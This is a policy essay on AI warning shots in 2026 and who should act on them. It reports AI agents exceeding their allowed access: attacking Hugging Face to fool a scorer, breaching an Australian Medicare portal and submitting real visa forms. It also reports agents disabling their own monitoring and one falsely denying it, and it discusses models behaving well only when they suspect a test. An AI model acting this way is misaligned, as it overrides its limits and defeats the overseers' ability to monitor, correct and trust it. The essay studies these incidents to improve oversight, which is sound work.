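METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Early reports were wrong to assume that the agents wanted to steal the answers, because the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answer to any task. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and most of them attacked Hugging Face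 to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents noted in their reasoning logs that the attack was outside their task. One carried on because the task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it", much as the students in the smoke-filled room took their cue from one another. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did.

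METR's message counts are more reliable than its labels for the agents' motives. It counted messages from the agents' own message board, but it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to label the motives. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI also chose which dates METR could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information.

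### Eight weeks of earlier signs

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff had seen parts of the problem since May.

| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know of the board or grasp its importance |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were probing the network and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
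| July 5 | The software server had crashed, and staff found signs of a takeover | They repaired it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI had therefore collected good evidence before the attack. Staff misinterpreted it on June 27, when they had found the agents and their message board but did not consider them dangerous enough to stop the test. News of the late-May sighting also did not reach the people who needed it, just as the CIA's knowledge of Mihdhar's visa had not reached the FBI. The July 5 repair happened to erase the message board, but nobody had dealt with the agents' habit of using one, and they built another on July 8.

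OpenAI also missed some evidence because it did not run its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Hindsight also makes the June alert look clearer than it was. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing.

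OpenAI had strategic warning too. It took part in a pilot assessment of the danger of agents going rogue inside four AI companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists earlier cases, most of which Anthropic or OpenAI had published, and cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones.

### Malice, accident or persistence

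At first, people reasonably suspected a human attacker. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift from hackers using AI to AI leading the hacking. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and did not know that it had begun as a test at another AI company.

After OpenAI's announcement, people disagreed about how alarming the incident was. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", as did *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), an article from the think tank CNAS. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses Charles Perrow's term for accidents in complex systems that even flawless management cannot prevent. It compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly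 a tenth of the internet. Within weeks, the worm led to the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers. International cooperation between such teams took more than a decade longer.

Both views treat the incident as a lesson that did little harm. But the term "normal accident" fits the evidence imperfectly, because better management could probably have prevented this one. Staff could have stopped the test on June 27, and the monitors already existed. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. This is reassuring about the products, but less so about research inside AI companies, where developers sometimes turn off safeguards to see what a model can do.

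In September, OpenAI confirmed another case, in which its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI saw the wiki incident as another example of misbehaviour it had already described, according to SiliconANGLE, while it had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security breach and disclosed it promptly. CNAS quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that companies feel more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, so incidents inside their own systems can stay hidden.

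By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, months before the public learned of them. The Australian government did not learn of a June breach of a Medicare portal until September.

On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. If over-persistence is the cause, agents should weaken monitoring mainly when it interferes with a task, which researchers could test. Over-persistence doesn't explain the false denial as well, though the denial might have been a mistake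 rather than a lie.

These cases matter more than their direct effects suggest, because OpenAI's main remedy after July was more monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's tests of Astra, its next model, found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour. Both developments make it harder to collect evidence, the first link in the chain.

### When a quiet test proves little

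Companies also test models for danger before release, and they tend to take good behaviour in these tests as a sign of safety. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the risk could stop being low as models become more capable, even if their test results stay the same.

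Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could therefore pass nearly all such tests.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 98% of the time, while an unsafe one passes 95% of the time if it suspects it is being tested and 30% of the time if it doesn't.

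| How often the unsafe model suspects a test | How often it passes | Chance a model is unsafe after passing, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | 4.0% |
| 96% | 92.4% | 9.5% |

Passing the test cuts the risk by more than half in the first case but hardly changes it in the second. The pass rates are invented. Also, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave just as it would otherwise. Researchers can check this by comparing how the model behaves when it does and doesn't voice suspicion, but that is difficult if it is suspicious 96% of the time.

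The Hugging Face agents knew they were in a test and behaved badly, but the test measured hacking ability, and they thought a high score depended on deceiving the scorer. A model that aims for a high score may cheat in a hacking test and behave perfectly in a test of good behaviour, so neither result would show what it does when nobody is scoring it.

### Whether warning shots change behaviour

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in such training or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the June 27 choice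 to continue the test while its significance was unclear.

In September, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. That month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released.

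The shelved model is the best of this evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. The employees' doubts show that people inside the companies believe the warnings, but not that the companies will act on them. Some evidence also points the other way. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that in August OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups.

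*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect warning shots to fail. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes nearly everything, but either player's deployment might cause a catastrophe that would hurt both equally. Each player compares deploying now with letting the other deploy first.

A simplified version shows what happens. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deployment costs 10, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and costs each player D. Then:

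value of deploying first = (0.9 × 100) − 10 − 0.1D = 80 − 0.1D

value of coming second = −0.1D

advantage of deploying first = (80 − 0.1D) − (−0.1D) = 80

The damage from the catastrophe cancels out in the last line because each player faces it no matter who deploys. If D is 2,000, deploying first is worth −120 and coming second is worth −200, so both players race even though they would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In the simplified version, the region begins when D passes 800. A warning shot that raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 30% would reduce the advantage of deploying first only from 80 to 60.

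The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway and just as dangerously. If there is some chance that the rival will also wait, waiting might prevent the catastrophe, and the catastrophe's severity matters again. With D at 2,000, waiting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 40%. A warning shot could raise the chance if each company saw the incident and knew that the other had seen it, much as a fire alarm lets everyone leave together. Tan mentions an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players who choose before the race begins can settle on restraint if the danger is large enough.

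Another assumption is that second place is worth almost nothing. That was not true of AI companies in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling leading models. Tan would answer that general intelligence will be different because it would give whoever builds it first a decisive military and economic lead. If so, companies may learn from incidents now and still abandon restraint when they think general intelligence is close.

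Under this model, the California lawsuit could matter because a penalty that only the responsible company pays does not cancel out. In the simplified version, a penalty of more than 800 after a catastrophe would remove the advantage of deploying first. Tan puts the necessary liability at the full cost to both players. No company could pay that for a real catastrophe, and Tan acknowledges that nobody could collect it if humanity did not survive. Lawsuits over smaller incidents can at least make carelessness expensive before a catastrophe happens.

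### Learning from small incidents or getting used to them

People can conclude from repeated incidents with little harm that AI agents often escape control, or that nothing terrible happens when they do. People could likewise see either danger or reassurance in the shuttle flights that returned safely with damaged seals before *Challenger*, or in the quiet weeks in Hawaii before Pearl Harbor.

The evidence for the second lesson is weaker than it seems. OpenAI's 19 published cases, none of which led to a catastrophe, can rule out only a very high rate of catastrophe per incident. If one incident in seven led to a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance of 19 in a row without one (0.857^19). The cases are even weaker evidence about more capable models. Staff can also become calmer while the danger grows. If incidents rise from 10 to 100 a year while the share that would end in catastrophe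 falls from 1% to 0.5%, the expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, even though each incident is half as dangerous.

The number of incidents a company publishes doesn't show which lesson it has learned, because better monitoring finds more incidents. The time between the first sign of trouble and a decision to stop is a better measure. It was about eight weeks for the Hugging Face agents, and under OpenAI's new rule it should be about half an hour for the most severe alerts. If a company is learning, that time should stay short even when a release is due, and the company should find more of its incidents before outsiders do. Signs that it is becoming less sensitive to warnings would include longer delays, higher thresholds for stopping a test, and a habit of treating new kinds of incidents as familiar ones, as OpenAI did with the wiki.

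Outsiders would need records to check any of this. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Companies could also stage incidents without telling the staff on call, and record what share of them the staff stop and how quickly. If that share fell from one drill to the next, the staff would be getting used to the alerts, and the company could find this out before a real incident.

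## Who is responsible for warning about AI

A government usually learns of dangerous behaviour by an AI model only if the company that built the model notices it, recognises what it means and reports it. By December 2026 several public bodies wanted such reports, but the laws that required them covered only very serious incidents. It was also unclear which American official had to decide what to do when a report arrived.

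### Who holds the evidence

| Who | What they can see | Whom they tell |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Unreleased models, test records and incidents in their own systems | California and the EU by law, for serious incidents; the White House on demand |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Whatever a company agrees to show them | The company, and the public as far as their agreement allows |
| The US testing centre | Models that companies share voluntarily | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
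| US intelligence agencies | Foreign AI programmes, and reports that companies choose to send | The president |
| The UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests of companies' models | The British government, and often the public |

California's SB 53 sets short reporting deadlines only for a "critical safety incident". An incident qualifies if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if someone dies or is injured because a developer lost control of a model or an outsider obtained its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

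Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it caused death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, badly disrupted critical infrastructure, or breached laws protecting fundamental rights. An agent that breaks into a government website and hurts nobody would probably not meet this definition. Warning shots do limited harm, so reporting laws that mostly cover serious harm will leave out many of them.

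Companies also keep their newest models private for a while. CNAS estimated that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones, and found no government oversight of the internal models' capabilities.

Outside evaluators can improve warning, sometimes just by asking for records. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models broke into real systems. In August, while compiling material for the evaluator METR, it found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, according to SecurityWeek. The batch contained a record of a fourth break-in, from January.

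The UK institute can produce its own evidence. On August 4 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute has about $88 million a year and priority access to more than $2 billion of national computing. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about $10 million. CNAS and two other think tanks have recommended between $59 million and $100 million.

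### The Medicare portal and the visa forms

Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. So it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency in charge of the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later.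 The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

In the second case, Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of an American government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

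| Step | Medicare portal | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | June 19 | May and August |
| The company finds out | By August 12 | Late September |
| The company tells the agency | September 10 | October 8 |
| National leaders learn of it | About September 19 | October 9 |

The Medicare warning took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine. A rule requiring a report within a week of discovery would have saved at least 22 days. It would have made much less difference in the visa case, where Anthropic took roughly four months or more to find the first application but reported the case within about two weeks of finding it.

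A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not speed up discovery. It even gives a small advantage to a company that monitors its agents less, since an incident it never finds has no deadline. Slow discovery was also a problem in Philadelphia. In July, an Anthropic model sent the police there a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay.

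Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), calls the real-world impact of these cases minimal and rates them well below its earlier break-ins. That seems right about the harm, but the visa case is valuable as a warning because it was so ordinary. Nobody was testing the model's hacking ability, and a broken practice page was enough to send it to a live government system.

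OpenAI apologised on September 28 and admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. But better handling by OpenAI would not have fixed the problem on the Australian side, where the email failed in much the same way as the FBI agent's call to the Democratic National Committee's help desk in 2015. The sender had real evidence, but nobody had agreed beforehand who should receive it.

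### What Washington has done

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company is losing control of a model. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends regular government interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, inspectors based inside the companies, as at nuclear plants, response plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. Interviews and inspectors would matter most when a company's leaders have not noticed a problem or have decided not to report it, because officials could learn about it without relying on those leaders.

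The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the U.S. House on June 25, 2026, would require developers to report certain events to the Commerce Secretary within seven days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if no one is hurt. They would also have to report dangerous new abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

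OpenAI would probably have had to report the Medicare breach under the bill if the Secretary had designated the model as covered. The bill excludes behaviour that a developer elicits only through a test designed to elicit it, but this agent was researching spending. Even then, OpenAI would have had to tell only the US government, not the owner of the damaged system or a foreign government.

It also defines a near miss narrowly. A company would have to report one only if luck, or something else outside its own safeguards, had prevented the harm. This would spare companies a lot of paperwork. But to learn how often safeguards work, the Commerce Department would also need to count the times they did, just as inquiries need to count the flights that returned with undamaged seals.

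In July the bill was still with a House committee and had one sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Other bills would approach the problem differently:

- A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers hire licensed auditors, who would see company material and report to the testing centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- House Science Committee Republicans' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws.

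The White House moved faster after Anthropic's October disclosures. On October 9, its new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) announced that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. A company that depends on the administration's goodwill may well comply when an incident is obvious, but the demand is weaker in doubtful cases, where the company decides whether there is anything to report.

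Within days the force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then published voluntary practices for developers. As Hoefer explains, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and breaks the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Near misses include any event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident, a broader definition than the one in Moran's bill. Developers are also supposed to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and find the cause before restarting a system.

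These definitions fit the 2026 cases much better than the laws, which would miss most of them, but unlike the laws, the definitions are not legally binding.

### Whether reporting should protect a company

A frank report may show what a company's engineers knew and when, which is useful both for preventing the next incident and for suing the company. Moran's bill would therefore bar courts from using a report as evidence against the company that sent it. Federal, state and local governments could not use it to regulate the company or to bring a case, except to enforce the reporting law itself or to respond to a danger. They could still sue over the same incident with evidence they obtained independently.

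That seems a reasonable trade if investigators can get independent evidence, as they could after the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim published its own account. It is more troubling for incidents inside a company's own systems, because the report may be the only evidence outsiders have, and protecting it would then remove much of the threat of liability.

On November 12, the administration discussed legal protection mainly for likely victims of AI-powered attacks, rather than for the developers of the models. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes talks on encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force adopted no rule. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to lapse on December 11. In July, CNAS had proposed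 extending that law to cover AI models acting against their developers' intentions.

### A testing centre close to the White House

The Commerce Department's testing centre is the obvious place to check what companies report, but in April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity chiefs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White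 House office.

Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. The history of intelligence supports both views. Directors of National Intelligence lost influence when presidents preferred to listen to someone else, so distance from the president is a disadvantage. But a government's policy can also bias its agencies' judgments, as Roll thinks happened in Israel before October 2023. An administration that has promised to lead the world in AI can defend that policy more easily if the models are under control.

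The centre would reduce the danger and keep its access if it published its test results on a fixed schedule, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then see whether its findings had changed after the move, which they cannot do while the results stay unpublished.

### Easterly's weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a more ambitious arrangement in August. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she argues that the government should convene a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of Chinese models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence is, and what the government should do now if it were true.

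Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most likely scenarios, with the evidence for and against them, gaps in knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would receive it and be accountable for what happened next. That official could order more testing, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks none of this needs a new agency or law.

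The single recipient is the best part of the plan, because the current American arrangement risks leaving nobody in charge, as happened with Mihdhar and Hazmi. The Super Intelligence Force has several co-chairs and three subcommittees, and its chair, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence, so he has more than one job, as the old head of intelligence did. The voluntary practices offer separate channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

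Access to evidence is a bigger problem for the council, because its members can share only what they know. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July 5 incident could not have told the council about a message board they had not heard of. The employee interviews and resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed would help, as would a legal duty to monitor agents and keep records.

Easterly cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which competitors shared information about threats, as evidence that companies will talk. She admits it was imperfect and hard. But it mostly asked companies to discuss attackers they had in common, while an AI council would ask a company to describe its own failures in front of its rivals and of officials who might act against it.

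Under her format, Israeli ministers would have learned of their analysts' doubts in 1973. But reporting a dissent does not make leaders heed it, as the Iraq estimate showed. The company representatives might also all assume that their models are basically under control, and then their agreement would add little evidence. The council would need some members with no stake in a release, such as outside evaluators. The official could also be required to record what evidence would reverse each decision.

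Proposals also differ on what the official must do. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Secretary to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report of imminent serious harm, but not to take any other action. Easterly would make someone answerable for the decision. But a council asked every week for the most dangerous plausible story will always have one, and few people would still be reading closely after a long run of false alarms. If one assessment in 100 described a real danger, the official would have about an even chance of hearing 69 in a row, more than a year's worth, that did not (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5).

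As with Elazar's limited alert in 1973, a limited response can be justified when a drastic one is not. Suppose extra testing costs 1, halting a release costs 20, and either would avert a loss of 500 if the danger is real. Testing is worthwhile if the chance of real danger exceeds 0.2%, and a halt if it exceeds 4%. At 1%, the official should order the tests and let the release go ahead unless they reveal a problem. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But officials could agree on rough thresholds before a crisis, as Wasil and colleagues suggested with their triggers, and Congress could later check whether officials had followed them.

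## Would an AI catastrophe be unpredicted, or predicted and ignored?

Around September 11, 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, American officials and scholars argued over whether AI would cause the next disaster on that scale. Some thought that officials had lacked imagination in 2001 and needed to think harder about AI now, while one prominent critic thought that officials had imagined far too much.

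### The anniversary dispute

In its August 31 review, the House Intelligence Committee listed AI under "Black Swan" risks. The committee wrote that advanced language models could make it much easier for terrorists to carry out more destructive attacks, for example by helping them build a biological weapon, and that AI companies would find it difficult to prevent this completely. Because the committee described this danger in print, it is not a black swan by Taleb's definition, at least not for Congress. The label could do some harm because it gives officials the excuse Wucker complained about, that nobody could have seen the disaster coming.

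The committee proposed little against this danger beyond asking officials to consider how to keep AI tools from such people. Its recommendation covers only people who misuse AI, not AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Yet six weeks earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The committee was reviewing a report on terrorism, which probably explains the omission. O'Neill (2026) warned in *The Danger of Preparing for the Last Surprise* against this habit of letting the lessons of one catastrophe define how people see the next.

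Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the committee that AI presents a challenge similar to the "failure of imagination" that the 9/11 Commission found. But he described a government that could not take an unfamiliar threat seriously or connect information scattered between institutions. Those are failures to believe warnings and to pass them on, and they can happen even when somebody has imagined the danger. He added that the most important evidence about AI is in private companies. That probably makes it harder to pass on than information was between the CIA and the FBI, because both agencies worked for the same president.

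Philip Bobbitt, who directed strategic planning at the National Security Council under President Clinton, called the coming attacks using AI predictable. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) quotes his September 10 New York Times article, which names two of them: an AI-designed cyberattack on infrastructure such as finance and health care, and an attack by a small group, or even one person, with a pathogen designed using AI. Bobbitt says he predicted the September 11 attacks in a 1999 memo to the national security adviser. Even if he did, one correct forecast is weak evidence unless we also know what else he was predicting at the time.

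Lawson quotes these warnings to reject them. In his view, officials in the late 1990s imagined every conceivable new technological threat and did not know which to focus on, and alarm about AI repeats the mistake. He saw some of this himself as a student in the summer of 1999, when he wrote reports for a database of chemical and biological terrorism, including the attacks of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 but failed with anthrax, because it is extremely hard to turn a pathogen into a weapon.

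The 9/11 Commission's findings partly support Lawson. Analysts had applied their methods for imagining surprise attacks to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and to little else. Lawson's account may explain why nobody prepared for suicide hijackers, but it doesn't explain what happened to the leads about them, including why the CIA lost track of Mihdhar. Some of the exotic threats were also real, since anthrax letters killed five Americans that autumn. And the fear about AI is that it could supply the expertise Aum lacked, so the cult's failure is better evidence about unaided amateurs than about amateurs with a capable model.

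Lawson's point about attention is better supported. The committee's review describes ten kinds of threat, from drones to economic espionage, and only one of its 20 recommendations is mainly about the dangers of advanced AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared*, Bruce Hoffman and Farah Pandith also say that policymakers have been slow to recognise new technological threats, but they stress drones and social media. Officials again have a long list of threats, which is a good reason to rank them by likely damage and the cost of precautions, but not to ignore the unfamiliar ones.

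*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to a more specific prediction. Axios had reported in October that AI companies expected a major disaster within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and were rehearsing for the day after. Lawson replies that people have staged such exercises for 30 years. In one that RAND published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States, but in the real war of 2026, cyberattacks were the least effective of Iran's responses.

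If all we knew was that 30 years had passed without such a disaster, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of one in the next year at about 3%. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1 ÷ 32. The companies must believe that AI has changed the odds enormously. They may be right, and their warning, unlike most about AI, has a deadline. If no such attack has happened by October 2027, people should trust the next forecast less.

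### A false report about a Chinese ship

Other critics think the government is neglecting an existing danger, the military use of unreliable AI. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two well-known critics of the AI industry, argue that policymakers pay too much attention to hypothetical superintelligence. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, makes a similar case. Both articles rely on an incident that CNN reported on September 18.

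Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the CNN story, describe a report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out how this happened:

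1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other.
4. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board.
5. Officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

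The evidence for this comes from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times got no immediate answer from the command responsible for the Middle East (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion about what China would have done. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none when it docked in Saudi Arabia, and the dispute ended without fighting. A forced boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, but it would not necessarily have led to war with China.

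Officers in this case believed a false warning from a machine, as Hayes (2026) notes in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, whereas leaders in most of the failures described so far doubted a true one. The report's format seems to have mattered a great deal. Officers have learned to trust a standard report because it normally means that an analyst has weighed the evidence, but AI can now produce a report in that format when no one has. According to Schuler, the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking what AI tells them.

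A school bombing in the same war involved the opposite problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missile strike in late February that killed an estimated 120 children in Iran. Investigators blamed an intelligence analyst's missed note that the building was a school, and computer systems that did not share information. This was a failure to pass on a correct warning, much like those of 2001, and better software might have prevented it. The two cases suggest that AI could help get evidence to the right person but still interpret it poorly.

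The military had thought about AI and false information mainly as something enemies would use. In August, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). By then, an analyst in the same command had already produced the report on the Chinese ship, and no enemy was involved.

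### How exact a prediction has to be

Biddle complains that nobody has explained clearly how a language model could end humanity, and that even the scenarios about bioweapons and hacked infrastructure are short on detail. Very few people have predicted an AI catastrophe if a prediction has to include that detail, but a great many have if it only has to name the kind of disaster. The table grades the public warnings available by December 2026.

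| Catastrophe | Kind | Mechanism | Actor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | Partly: several rival accounts | Partly: a leading company's model | Rarely: 2030 in one scenario |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes | Partly: a model supplies missing expertise | Partly: a small group or one person | No |
| Attack on infrastructure | Yes | Partly: AI finds and exploits software flaws | Partly: criminals, terrorists or a hostile state | Yes: by October 2027, according to AI companies |
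| Military misreading | Yes | Yes: an AI error reaches commanders as a normal report | Partly: armed forces that use AI for intelligence | No |

The military case has the clearest mechanism because something very like it has already happened. Analysts had also foreseen this kind of event, warning that careless use of AI in defence systems could lead to catastrophic miscalculation (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). None of the four rows amounts to tactical warning, since nobody has named a particular model, target or week.

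A date also adds less to a forecast than it seems to if the forecaster says only that something "could" happen. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That statement would not be proven wrong if the decade ended without such a catastrophe.

How specific a warning must be depends on what someone might do about it. A health minister can stockpile protective equipment knowing only that an engineered pandemic is possible. A government can require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their customers, even if it doesn't know which group will place a dangerous order. But an official needs evidence about a particular model to cancel its release, or about a particular attack to cut a particular power station off from the internet.

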